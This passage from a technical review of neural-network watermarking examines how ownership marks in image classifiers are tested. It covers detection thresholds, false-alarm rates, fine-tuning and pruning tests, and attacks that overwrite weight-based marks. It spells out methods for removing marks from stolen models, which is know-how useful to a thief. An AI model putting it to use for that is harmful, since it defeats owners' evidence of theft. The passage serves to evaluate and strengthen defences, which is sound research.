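For the experiments, Lukas and colleagues turned this aim into a rule with two conditions. Let $M$ be the marked model, $M_1$ the surrogate, $b$ the owner's reading and $\tau$ the decision threshold. The attack succeeds if

$$b(M_1) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{acc}(M) - \mathrm{acc}(M_1) \le 5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Without the second condition, an attacker could succeed by filling the file with random numbers. Lee and colleagues likewise discarded surrogate models that lost more than 5% in accuracy.

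Other definitions can lead to very different conclusions. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts the rule in Adi's game with a stricter standard, full removal. With 100 secret images, ten classes and a tolerance of 5%, the owner fails the paper's version of Adi's check once recall falls below 85%. Full removal requires a recall of 15% or less, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A surrogate model that still returned half the secret labels would therefore count as a successful attack under Adi's rule, even though an unrelated model would almost never match that many.

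*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines removal for use in formal proofs. The surrogate model must give exactly the same output as the original on every ordinary input and a different output on at least one secret input. This definition suits proofs better than ownership disputes, because no sensible owner would drop a claim over one missing label, and a thief needs a model that works well but doesn't need it to match the original exactly.

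### Setting the threshold from unmarked models

The threshold should depend on how many bits of a key unmarked models match, but the papers Lukas and colleagues surveyed described no method for setting it. They generated 100 random 100-bit keys for each scheme and tried every key on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. For a trigger-set scheme, each "bit" is a secret input, which counts as a match if the model returns the prearranged output. They fitted a normal curve to the number of matches and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time.

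| Scheme | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida (weights) | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Adi (abstract images) | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Noise (IBM) | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Frontier Stitching | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| BlackMarks | 62.3% | 80.7% |

The first two rows follow from simple probability. If an unmarked model matches each of $n$ items independently with probability $q$, the normal curve puts the 5% threshold at about

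$$\tau \approx q + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Each bit of Uchida's message has two possible values, so $q = 0.5$ and the threshold for 100 bits is 58.2%. Adi's labels have ten possible values on CIFAR-10, which gives a threshold of 14.9%, and 1,000 on ImageNet, which gives 0.6%.

The method's normal curve is a poor fit when the expected number of matches is far below one, as it is for Adi's scheme on ImageNet. The threshold there is 0.7%, so one matching label in a hundred is enough to declare the mark present. If each label has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, an unrelated model will produce at least one match about 9.5% of the time, nearly double the intended rate.

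Guessing alone doesn't explain the other three rows. Frontier Stitching uses slightly altered photographs, half of which fool the original network, and trains the marked network to classify them all correctly. An unmarked network may also classify many of them correctly. Its score can rise if its makers train it to resist manipulated images, so an honest company could appear to have stolen the marked network. BlackMarks also uses altered photographs, and alterations designed for one network often affect others in the same way. In the Noise scheme, all the secret images share one label, so a network that happens to put noisy pictures in that class will match many of them. This probably explains the high CIFAR-10 threshold.

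When the owner draws the message or labels at random, the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate. In *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023) explain that this works for image watermarks because a random message will match about half the bits decoded from any unmarked image. The same reasoning holds for Uchida's and Adi's schemes, but the rate for BlackMarks has to be measured on real models.

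Measurements on 20 or 30 models can't support a strong claim about the false-alarm rate. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for marks in images, audio and video, calculates that showing a rate below one in a thousand requires 3,688 independent unmarked items with no false alarms. By the same calculation, 30 models with no false alarms show only that the rate is below about 12%. Trying 100 keys on each of 30 models helps, but the 3,000 readings are not independent because each model contributes 100 of them. Some newer schemes include a threshold. *RandMark* (2026), a watermark for general-purpose vision models, sets one using a statistical test with an estimated false-alarm rate.

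### Stronger proof makes removal easier

A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for an accusation of theft. An owner who checked 200 innocent services would expect to accuse ten of them. For $n$ independent bits, the exact chance that an unmarked model matches at least $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

The table applies this to a message of 100 bits. The last column assumes that every bit was correct before the attack.

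| Bits the owner must read correctly | Chance that an unmarked model passes | Wrong bits that defeat the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.4% | 42 |
| 74 | About 1 in 1.2 million | 27 |
| 90 | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ | 11 |

The first row uses the 58.2% threshold, rounded up to a whole bit. Raising the threshold to 74% protects innocent companies much better, but the attacker then has to spoil only 27 bits instead of 42.

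*TATTOOED* illustrates the last row. It accepts that a reading above 58% could be reasonable proof of ownership but requires 90%, to emphasise how well its mark survives. An attack that left 85 of 100 bits correct would count as a removal, although the chance of an unmarked model reading that high is less than one in a trillion. *NeuralMark* similarly requires 88.28% of 256 bits to be correct, which gives a false-alarm chance of roughly one in $10^{38}$ but lets an attacker defeat the test by spoiling 31 bits.

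Lee and colleagues measured the same effect on 55 marked models, one for each combination of 11 schemes and five datasets. When they counted a mark as present at a trigger-set recall of 10% or more, fine-tuning removed it from 19 models. When they raised the threshold to 80%, the same attack removed it from 36. A given threshold is also easier to reach by chance on a dataset with fewer classes. With 100 randomly labelled images, an unrelated ten-class model reaches 10% recall more than half the time, while an unrelated 100-class model does so less than once in ten million tries.

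The low thresholds that Lukas and colleagues used thus favour the schemes they tested. A mark that fails a 5% threshold would also fail any stricter one, so requiring evidence strong enough for a court could have increased the number of failures they found but could not have reduced it.

An owner can ease the conflict with a longer message. With 1,000 independent bits, a threshold of about 57.5% brings the false-alarm rate down to one in a million, because the share of bits that match by chance stays closer to half in a longer message. This helps only if the layer can hold the extra bits without harming the model, and if attacks don't damage many bits at once. Since an owner or a court might choose a different threshold, an evaluator should publish the share of bits that matched as well as the verdict.

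### Why zero is a bad target

An attacker who drives the reading to zero has not removed the watermark, because the owner can recover the message by flipping every bit back. In Uchida's scheme, an attacker could get every bit wrong by reversing the sign of every weight in the marked layer, which reverses the sign of each projection and so flips each bit. An unmarked model gets about half the bits right, and its chance of getting all 100 wrong is one in $2^{100}$, the same as its chance of getting them all right.

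Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a double-tail detector, which counts a reading as evidence if it is either far above or far below 50%. For 100 bits and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the upper threshold rises only from 74 to 75, and the owner can also count readings of 25 or less. To avoid detection, the attacker then has to leave a reading between 26 and 74. The owner should adopt the rule in advance, because adding the lower threshold after seeing the result raises the false-alarm rate.

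Lukas and colleagues checked only the upper threshold, so their study counted a reading of zero as a removal. They noticed that inverting the filters would produce such a reading but badly damage the model, and their own attack moves the weights only part of the way toward inversion. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that some sign changes can be undone. An owner who knows the protected model's signs may be able to restore them and recover the mark.

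For trigger sets, the target is the recall of an unmarked model, which is about 10% on a ten-class task. If each match is an independent one-in-ten chance, an unmarked model would miss all 100 secret labels only about once in 38,000 tries. A recall of exactly zero is therefore suspicious on this task, though it is normal on a task with 1,000 classes.

An attacker can aim for chance-level agreement with the secret message without knowing the message. Jiang and colleagues' attack on images pushes the decoded bits towards a random string, which matches any message in about half the positions. The attacker still can't check the result without the key. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) describes this disadvantage as an information asymmetry.

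Besides practising on other models, an attacker can partly get around this by training a classifier to tell marked models from unmarked ones, as *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* proposes. The attacker trains many models of both kinds, records their first-layer weights and average activations, and trains the classifier on these records. The method worked for three kinds of trigger-set mark on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits. Training many accurate models is hard for someone who steals because they lack data, though the paper suggests that a third party could offer the check as a service. An evaluator should hide the key from the attack while it runs, and use it only to score the finished surrogate model.

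### Harm to the model

The limit of five percentage points is a convention, and how much damage it allows depends on the task. The CIFAR-10 models of Lukas and colleagues had an accuracy of 94.2%, so a five-point loss would nearly double their error rate, from 5.8% to 10.8%. On ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.5%, the same loss would increase the error rate by only about a fifth. The exact limit mattered little to their conclusions, because the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet. It matters more when a removal only just stays within the limit, and an evaluator should then report how far the watermark reading falls at several levels of accuracy loss.

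Average accuracy can also hide serious damage. Lukas and colleagues saw some models lose the ability to recognise an entire class while the owner was embedding the mark. On ImageNet this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, so they recommend checking each class separately. The same check is useful after an attack, since customers of a bird-identification service will notice if it can no longer recognise one species. Compression can also cause uneven damage. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruned and quantised image classifiers kept similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images.

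Two models with equal accuracy may also answer different questions correctly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right a flip. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models answered different questions correctly.

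How much flips matter depends on who is using the model. A company that compresses its own model may need the answers to stay the same because other software relies on them. A thief's customers never see the original model and have no reason to care which answers changed, as long as the service is equally good. Flips are therefore a better measure of harm in robustness tests than in removal tests, where overall and per-class accuracy better reflect what the thief needs.

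Singh's advice on declaring a margin applies to both. The evaluator should state the largest acceptable loss in advance and use enough examples to rule out anything larger, because a small test may find no difference between two models even when one is worse. At the typical rate of flips in Singh's data, showing that two models are within two points of each other takes about 1,855 questions, and a one-point margin takes four times as many. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are enough at that rate, but a specialised medical collection may be too small. Both models must also be scored the same way. In one case, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from a language model's text, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

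Standard test sets contain few unusual inputs, so damage to a model's performance on them can go unnoticed. The secret inputs in a trigger set are unusual too, but a removal attack is supposed to change the model's behaviour on those, so an evaluator shouldn't count that change as harm. Failures on dark or blurred photographs should count, because customers send them. If the surrogate model fails on such photographs while keeping its score on clean test images, the removal has damaged it more than the accuracy loss suggests.

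## Testing against fine-tuning, pruning and compression

Tests of a watermark usually start with changes that users ordinarily make to a model. The evaluator makes one of these changes to a marked model, then reads the mark and measures the model's accuracy. They repeat this at several strengths, for example pruning 10% of the weights, then 20%, then 50%. The result is informative only if the model still works afterwards and the change was large enough to threaten a mark. Many published tests fail one of these conditions.

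### Early results

Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network and then fine-tuned it without the embedding loss $E_R$. They tested one network trained and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and another trained on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All 256 bits remained correct in both cases. Fine-tuning weakened the mark slightly, raising $E_R$ by a factor of 1.8 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. But the soft bits still averaged above 0.98, and a bit flips only when its soft value crosses 0.5.

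Li and colleagues reported similar tests of Uchida's scheme in their 2021 survey. They fine-tuned marked networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Separately, they set a random 10% or 20% of the marked layer's weights to zero. The message had no wrong bits in any of these tests.

| Entries in $w$ | Message | Test error before | After fine-tuning | After zeroing weights |
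|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 256 bits | 7.97% | 8.11% | 10.23% (10% zeroed) |
| 1,152 | 256 bits | 7.98% | 7.58% | 8.49% (10% zeroed) |
| 2,304 | 256 bits | 7.75% | 7.90% | 8.73% (20% zeroed) |
| 2,304 | 4,096 bits | 8.60% | 8.26% | 9.69% (10% zeroed) |

Uchida and colleagues pruned much further, removing the smallest weights first. They found no wrong bits after removing 65% of the marked layer's weights and two wrong bits out of 256 after removing 80%, few enough for an error-correcting code to repair.

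The mark survives pruning because small weights contribute little to the projections that encode the message. In the toy example from the first section, the marked weights were $(0.34,\ -0.07,\ -0.01,\ 0.18)$ and the projections were 0.57 and $-0.31$, which decode to 10. Setting the two smallest weights to zero changes the projections to 0.52 and $-0.16$, which still decode to 10. Setting only the largest weight to zero changes them to 0.23 and 0.03, which flips the second bit.

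Uchida and colleagues reported the bit errors at each pruning rate but not the accuracy of the pruned network. This omission matters because the survey found that zeroing a random tenth of one layer could raise the test error from 7.97% to 10.23%. Engineers who compress a model often retrain it after pruning to recover the lost accuracy. A realistic test should therefore read the mark after both pruning and retraining, since retraining also changes the remaining weights.

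The same researchers did not test quantisation, on the grounds that it affects a network less than pruning does. The arithmetic supports them at moderate settings. If the weights in a layer span a range $R$, storing them with $B$ bits gives $2^B$ evenly spaced levels, and rounding moves a weight by at most

$$\frac{R}{2\,(2^B - 1)}.$$

With 8 bits, that is about 0.2% of the range. With 2 bits it is about 17%, which is enough to ruin most networks.

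### The MPAI standard

MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) is a formal standard for such tests. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is a non-profit standards body founded in 2020. The standard's current version is 1.1, from December 2025. The engineering association IEEE (2026) has adopted the earlier version 1 as its standard 3309-2026.

The procedure for watermarks has five steps:

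1. Train $M$ unmarked networks and choose $D$ messages.
2. Embed each message in each network. This gives $M \times D$ marked networks, and the tester also keeps the $M$ unmarked ones.
3. Apply one change, at one strength, to all $M \times (D+1)$ networks.
4. Check every network for the mark. Count the false alarms and the misses, and compute the share of each message that reads wrongly.
5. Repeat with other strengths and other changes.

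| Change | Strengths to test |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to weights | Noise with 0.1 to 0.3 times the spread of the layer's weights |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1% to 90% of every layer, or up to 99.99% of a single layer |
| Pruning random weights | 1% to 10% |
| Quantisation | 32 bits down to 2 |
| Fine-tuning | Up to half as many epochs as the original training |
| Distillation | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, for 1 to 100 epochs |
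| Overwriting | 2 to 4 further marks |

Changing the unmarked networks too is a good idea, because it shows whether pruning or fine-tuning makes false alarms more likely. But the standard divides the number of false alarms by the total number of networks, marked and unmarked. For example, a tester who uses ten networks and nine messages has 90 marked and ten unmarked networks. A detector that wrongly finds a mark in every unmarked network would get a false-alarm rate of 10%, when the true rate is 100%. A tester who follows the standard should also report false alarms as a share of the unmarked networks alone.

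The robustness procedure does not include measuring the accuracy of the changed networks and sets no pass mark. It specifies fine-tuning only by the number of epochs, with no learning rate, so two laboratories could follow it and run tests of very different severity.

MPAI (2026) has since published a companion specification of watermarking technologies, with trials that do report the harm to the model. Its methods include a weight watermark like Uchida's and a trigger-set watermark like Adi's. The table shows results for ResNet8, a small image classifier. The values in the last two columns appear, from their size, to be percentage increases in the model's error rate, but the document's formula does not specify the measure.

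| Change | Wrong bits, weight mark | Trigger-set recall | Error increase, weight-marked model | Error increase, trigger-marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more epochs of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantising to 6 bits | 0% | 100% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Quantising to 4 bits | 0% | 54% | 13% | 39% |
| Quantising to 2 bits | 0% | 12% | 345% | 249% |
| Pruning 20% | 0% | 95% | 3.1% | 16% |
| Pruning 50% | 0% | 30% | 73% | 161% |
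| Pruning 90% | 0% | 10% | 372% | 273% |

The weight mark survives every test, but several of these results are worthless as evidence. A 345% increase in the error rate would take a model from 20% errors to about 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Nobody would steal or use such a model, so it doesn't matter that its mark is still readable. The trigger-set mark's failures at 2 bits and at 90% pruning don't matter for the same reason. (According to the accompanying text, that mark was retrieved in every quantisation and pruning test, but the figures contradict this.) Both marks survive at the settings that leave the model working well, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

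The fine-tuning row has the opposite problem, because fine-tuning changed the model too little. MPAI also tried a third method, which records the values of 512 secretly chosen weights and later checks how well the current values correlate with the recorded ones. For a mark inserted before training began, the correlation in ResNet8 was 0.713 after one extra epoch and 0.712 after ten. The extra training barely altered the pattern of the weights, so a fragile mark would probably have passed too.

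### Eleven trigger-set schemes on five datasets

Lee and colleagues gave trigger-set watermarks a harder test, using 55 marked models across five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Before any attack, most of the models gave more than 99% of their secret labels. The main exceptions were models marked with the scheme that entangles secret inputs with ordinary training data, which gave 16% on CIFAR-10, 61% on TinyImageNet and 63% on CIFAR-100.

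For pruning, they removed between 5% and 80% of the smallest weights and kept the result with the lowest recall among those that reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Recall was below 80% after pruning in only seven models. Three of these were the entangled models that had started below 80%, so pruning pushed at most four models below that level.

This agrees with what the schemes' designers had found, but the test was mild. Lee and colleagues report pruning only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. ResNet-56, the network they used for most models on three of the five datasets, has only one such layer, which holds a tiny share of its weights. Pruning the convolutional layers might have had a larger effect. In its comparison of attack budgets, *SEW*, the 2026 work on trigger-set marks, likewise treats pruning as an attack that needs little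 data or training but somewhat reduces the model's accuracy.

Fine-tuning did far more damage. The attacker trained each model for ten epochs on half of the test set plus pictures from another collection, which the marked model had labelled. The traffic-sign models, for instance, trained on signs and CIFAR-100 pictures. This removed the mark from 19 models if 10% recall counts as proof, and from 36 if the owner needs 80%. Three of the 36 are the entangled models that were already below 80% before the attack.

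The table gives recall after fine-tuning for five of the schemes. An asterisk marks a model that lost more than 5% in accuracy, which Lee and colleagues did not count as a successful removal.

| Secret inputs | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images (IBM) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Noise (IBM) | 6% | 84% | 99% | 0.4% | 94% |
| Stamped photographs (IBM) | 57% | 0.4% | 25% | 0% | 13%* |
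| Abstract images (Adi) | 51% | 51% | 60% | 100% | 26%* |
| DeepSigns, black-box version | 11% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The noise scheme shows why testing on one dataset is not enough. Its recall was 99% on CIFAR-10 but close to zero on TinyImageNet, so a test on CIFAR-10 alone would have made it look robust.

More surprisingly, the scheme whose secret images are unrelated to the task was the only one to keep its mark on all five datasets. In their survey, Li and colleagues argued that such a mark should be weaker and easy to remove by fine-tuning, because the network can learn separate features for it. Lee and colleagues point out that the unrelated-image and noise schemes give all their secret images the same label, so the network can learn a general rule instead of memorising a separate answer for each image. They also found that, on CIFAR-10, secret images from these two schemes needed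 larger alterations than those from two fragile schemes before the model changed its answer. A small shift in the model was therefore less likely to change their labels.

A shared label makes the watermark more durable, but it is also the likely reason for the noise scheme's high decision threshold on CIFAR-10, which means the owner needs a higher recall to prove ownership.

### Why earlier passes did not hold up

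Designers had already tested eight of the 11 schemes against fine-tuning. In Lee and colleagues' results, seven of these eight lost the mark on at least one dataset at the 80% threshold, and five did at the 10% threshold.

Part of the disagreement is only about how much recall counts as robust. Li and colleagues report in their survey that Adi's team fine-tuned marked models for 20 epochs on STL-10, another collection of photographs. Recall fell to 72% for a model first trained on CIFAR-10 and to 62% for one first trained on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues consider this good robustness, and recall that high is far above chance. Under an 80% threshold, however, both results would fail. Lee and colleagues measured recalls of 51% to 60% for the same scheme on three datasets, which isn't very different from what Adi's team had found.

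The threshold can't explain the result for DeepSigns, whose recall fell to 11% or less in every case. Lee and colleagues conclude that earlier fine-tuning tests "were too weak". They chose their own learning rates after exploratory experiments. Fine-tuning on pictures from other collections may also have helped remove the watermarks by changing how the model treats unusual inputs, which fine-tuning on ordinary photographs mostly doesn't affect.

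Some of the failures may also come from their own implementation. They rebuilt nine of the schemes from the original papers and whatever code was available, and a rebuilt mark could be more fragile than the original. This is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because fine-tuning also damaged the marks of the other two schemes, for which they ran the designers' code. Recall for one of these marks, which is tied to the network's normalisation layers, fell from 84% to 14% on MNIST and from 100% to 43% on GTSRB.

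### Learning rate, data and choice of layers

The learning rate is the easiest of these settings to overlook. Training programs usually start with a high rate and gradually lower it. Uchida and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.0008 over 200 epochs. For the same slope of the loss, training resumed at the final rate takes steps 125 times smaller than training resumed at the initial rate. The slope is also small on data the network has already learned, so even a long fine-tuning run at that rate can leave the weights almost unchanged.

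Learning rates are also hard to compare between papers. With plain gradient descent, the size of a step depends on the slope. The Adam method, which Lee and colleagues used, rescales each weight's step so that even weights with small slopes keep changing. Their rate of 0.0005 for most datasets may therefore be a harsher test than a higher rate used with plain gradient descent.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* shows how much a moderate increase in learning rate can matter. Its experiments include the paper's own watermark, NeuralMark, and VoteMark, an existing weight watermark that reads its message by majority vote. The researchers took marked models trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 at several learning rates, while also writing a second mark into each model. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but at the lowest rate the second mark did little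 harm by itself.

| Learning rate | VoteMark bit accuracy | VoteMark model accuracy | NeuralMark bit accuracy | NeuralMark model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 73.0% | 100% | 72.6% |
| 0.005 | 71.1% | 71.1% | 99.6% | 71.0% |
| 0.01 | 62.1% | 68.9% | 96.5% | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 56.3% | 51.7% | 60.5% | 51.9% |

A test only at a rate of 0.001 would rate the two marks as nearly equal. At 0.1, both are close to unreadable, but the models have lost about 21 points of accuracy. The useful comparison is between these rates, where VoteMark loses more than a quarter of its bits when accuracy falls by two points, while NeuralMark loses almost none. An evaluator should raise the rate in steps until the model's accuracy drops sharply, and report the state of the mark and the accuracy at each step.

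The choice of layers matters as well. In the paper's ordinary fine-tuning test, the researchers replaced the final classifier, trained for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.001, and either adjusted every layer or adjusted only the marked layer and the new classifier. NeuralMark kept all its bits both ways. Uchida's mark in a ResNet-18 network did not:

- Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it kept 97.3% of its bits when all layers changed and 70.3% when only the marked layer and classifier did. Model accuracy was 72.5% in the first case and 50.0% in the second.
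- Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it kept 100% and 85.9%, with model accuracies of 93.3% and 89.4%.

Freezing the other layers probably forces the marked layer to adapt more to the new task, so its weights move further. The researchers conclude that this restricted fine-tuning fails as an attack because it reduces accuracy too much. That is clearly right for the first pair of datasets. For the second, the model loses only about four points of accuracy, and the 85.9% result for Uchida's mark is below the 88.28% the paper requires as proof of ownership. The attack therefore removed the mark by the paper's threshold and the usual allowance of five points of lost accuracy, although an owner who accepted 58% would still have detected it.

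The new task also affects how well a watermark survives. Uchida's watermark lost no bits when all layers of the network were fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but it lost some from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the network had to learn to distinguish ten times as many classes. Fine-tuning on the original data, as in the survey's 20-epoch test, is the mildest case and an unlikely one, since customers mostly fine-tune a model to make it do something new.

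*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* improves on most of the tests above by putting an unmarked model through the same fine-tuning. When fine-tuned from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with most layers frozen, the unmarked ResNet-18 reached 49.7% accuracy, about the same as the models carrying Uchida's mark, VoteMark or NeuralMark. Their low accuracy therefore comes from freezing the layers, not from damage to the mark. Without this control, a reader might think that disturbing these marks ruins the model. The model carrying GreedyMark, which hides its message in weights chosen for their importance, reached only 19.9%, so freezing alone cannot explain its low accuracy.

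### Drawing conclusions from a pass or a failure

A watermarking scheme is unfit for ownership disputes if realistic fine-tuning removes the mark while the model remains accurate. A thief could remove the mark unknowingly by adapting the model to a new product. Before rejecting the scheme, the evaluator should check that the mark was readable before fine-tuning and that the failure does not depend on an unusually strict threshold. If both checks pass, the evaluator can stop testing, because more elaborate attacks would only confirm the failure.

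Passing these tests supports only the claim that the mark survives these changes, at these strengths, on these models and data. It is weak evidence that the mark would survive someone who chooses a procedure in order to remove it. The unrelated-image scheme kept more than 92% recall on all five datasets under plain fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues pushed recall below 80% on three of them once the attacker could imitate the secret images.

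## Attacks on marks stored in the weights

Anyone who has a model's file can change the weights that carry a watermark. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those weights to suit a new task, which often leaves the watermark intact. An attacker who knows how the owner reads the watermark can instead choose changes that disrupt that reading with the least damage to the model.

### Detecting a mark from the spread of the weights

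The first published attack on Uchida's scheme began by finding the mark. In *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum noticed that embedding a message increases the variance of the weights (how widely they spread around their average), so an unusually wide spread suggests that a layer is marked. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) also grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits in the message, so an attacker can estimate its length.

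The survey explains the effect with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Embedding Uchida's mark pushes the projection of the averaged weights $w_i$ onto each row $x_i$ of the secret table away from zero. The inequality limits how far a projection can go:

$$\Big|\sum_i x_i w_i\Big|^2 \;\le\; \sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i w_i^2 \;\approx\; M \sum_i w_i^2$$

The last step holds because the $M$ numbers $x_i$ come from a standard normal distribution, so their squares average about 1. If the weights average about zero, $\sum_i w_i^2$ is $M$ times their variance. Li and colleagues conclude that larger projections mean a larger variance.

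That conclusion does not follow from the inequality alone, which gives only the largest projection that a given variance allows. For a random row, the projection is typically about as large as the length of $w$, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, while the bound is $\sqrt{M}$ times that length. In Uchida's main experiment $M$ was 576, so the bound was 24 times the typical value. Training could make one projection much larger by turning $w$ towards the secret row, without making $w$ longer.

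A better argument uses the fact that all $T$ projections have to be large at once. If $T$ is smaller than $M$, the shortest $w$ that gives every projection the right sign and a size of $c$ has a length of about

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{M-T}}.$$

For 256 bits and 576 weights, the required length is $0.89c$. A soft bit of 0.98 requires a projection of about 3.9, so $w$ needs a length of about 3.5. Before training, the weights of such a layer commonly have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging 64 filters reduces this to less than 0.01, so $w$ has a length of about 0.18. Ordinary training changes these numbers too, but there is no reason to expect it to lengthen $w$ twentyfold. Longer messages are easier to detect because the required length rises with $T$.

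The training method also affects how visible the mark is. *Adam and the Ants* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González, 2020) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. At the start of embedding, the slope for each weight is a sum of random numbers from the secret table, some large and some small. Adam evens out their sizes and keeps mainly their signs, so the weights move up or down by similar amounts. This creates sharp spikes in the weight distribution, which an attacker can easily spot. The paper proposes building the secret table from block-orthonormal projections to make the scheme usable with Adam.

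In *RIGA*, the original attackers, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), also proposed a defence. They trained a second neural network to distinguish the marked weights from those of unmarked models, and penalised the marked model whenever this detector succeeded. They tested this defence against an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the marked layer, and who trains a separate detector on many marked and unmarked models. Without the defence, the attacker's detector was more than 90% accurate on DeepSigns and even more accurate on Uchida's scheme and RIGA. With the defence, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

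The defence takes a lot of compute, because its detector learns what normal weights look like from 500 unmarked models trained for each task. An owner can do this for a small classifier, but it is hardly practical for a model that takes weeks to train. Hiding the mark also does not prevent removal, because an attacker who does not know which layer is marked can write new marks into several or all layers, as *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges.

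### Writing a second mark over the first

After estimating the length of the mark, Wang and Kerschbaum embedded a new message with their own random key, which made the owner's message unreadable. In *RIGA* they attribute this to the simplicity of the owner's reading method, arguing that a random second key will probably resemble the owner's in some bit positions. This explanation is doubtful for a layer with hundreds of averaged weights, because two random rows of 576 numbers typically have a correlation of only about 0.04.

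The size of the change to $w$ explains the damage better. Suppose the second mark moves $w$ by a distance $d$ in a direction unrelated to the owner's key. Each of the owner's projections then changes by a random amount with standard deviation $d$. A bit whose projection had size $c$ flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $d$ is half of $c$, about 2% of the bits flip. If $d$ equals $c$, 16% do, and if it is twice $c$, 31% do. The share approaches 50% but does not go beyond it, except by chance.

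This fits Chen and colleagues' results from overwriting Uchida's mark. Longer second messages from the attacker did more damage to the original mark, until about half its bits were wrong. A longer message needs a larger change to the weights. Even when the attacker's message had four times as many bits as there were weights carrying the mark, only 53% of the mark's bits were wrong.

An attacker can also enlarge the change by making the second message count for more in the loss, with a much higher $\lambda$ than the owner used. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* varies $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000. The table shows the results for VoteMark, the weight watermark that takes a majority vote, in models moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

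| Attacker's $\lambda$ | Owner's bits read correctly | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 97.3% | 72.4% |
| 100 | 93.8% | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | 56.6% | 70.7% |

An evaluator who tried only the owner's setting, $\lambda = 1$, would find that the mark withstands overwriting. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the mark is close to unreadable, yet the model loses only about two points of accuracy, because the attacker trains it on the task and the second message together, as the owner did with the first. A test of overwriting must therefore raise $\lambda$ until either the mark or the model fails.

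NeuralMark, the scheme that this paper proposes, kept all its bits even at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. When the researchers moved models from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at that strength, Uchida's scheme kept 53.9% and VoteMark 59.4%. NeuralMark makes it unlikely that two people who follow its procedure will write to the same weights:

1. The owner draws a random secret key and puts it through a hash function, which turns it into a 256-bit message that looks random. Changing the key even slightly produces an unrelated message.
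2. The owner lines the message up against the layer's weights, repeating it as often as necessary, and keeps only the weights that fall on a 1.
3. The owner repeats this selection on the remaining weights, four rounds in all, which leaves about one weight in 16.
4. The owner averages the selected weights in groups and embeds the message in the averages, much as in Uchida's scheme.

An attacker who does the same with a different key gets a different message, and therefore a different selection of weights. If the two selections are unrelated, the attacker's includes only about one in 16 of the weights in the owner's. The attacker can then make the second message very strong without directly altering most of the weights that carry the first.

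This protection depends on the attacker following the owner's procedure. An attacker who knows the method can write several marks with different keys, and 36 of them would cover about 90% of the owner's weights. The attacker could also use Uchida's simpler scheme, which writes to the whole layer. Wang and Kerschbaum tested RIGA against an attack of the first kind, embedding a new message with a new key in every epoch. If NeuralMark did well against both attacks, that would be much better evidence than its result against one filtered mark.

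RIGA's watermark lost no bits when an attacker repeatedly overwrote it with new messages of 256 or 512 bits on three tasks. The owner reads the message with a small neural network instead of a table of random numbers, and trains that network together with the marked model. The attacker knew everything about the scheme except the reading network's weights. This is strong evidence that RIGA resists overwriting, but the mark still depends on weights being in particular positions, which gives an attacker another way to defeat it.

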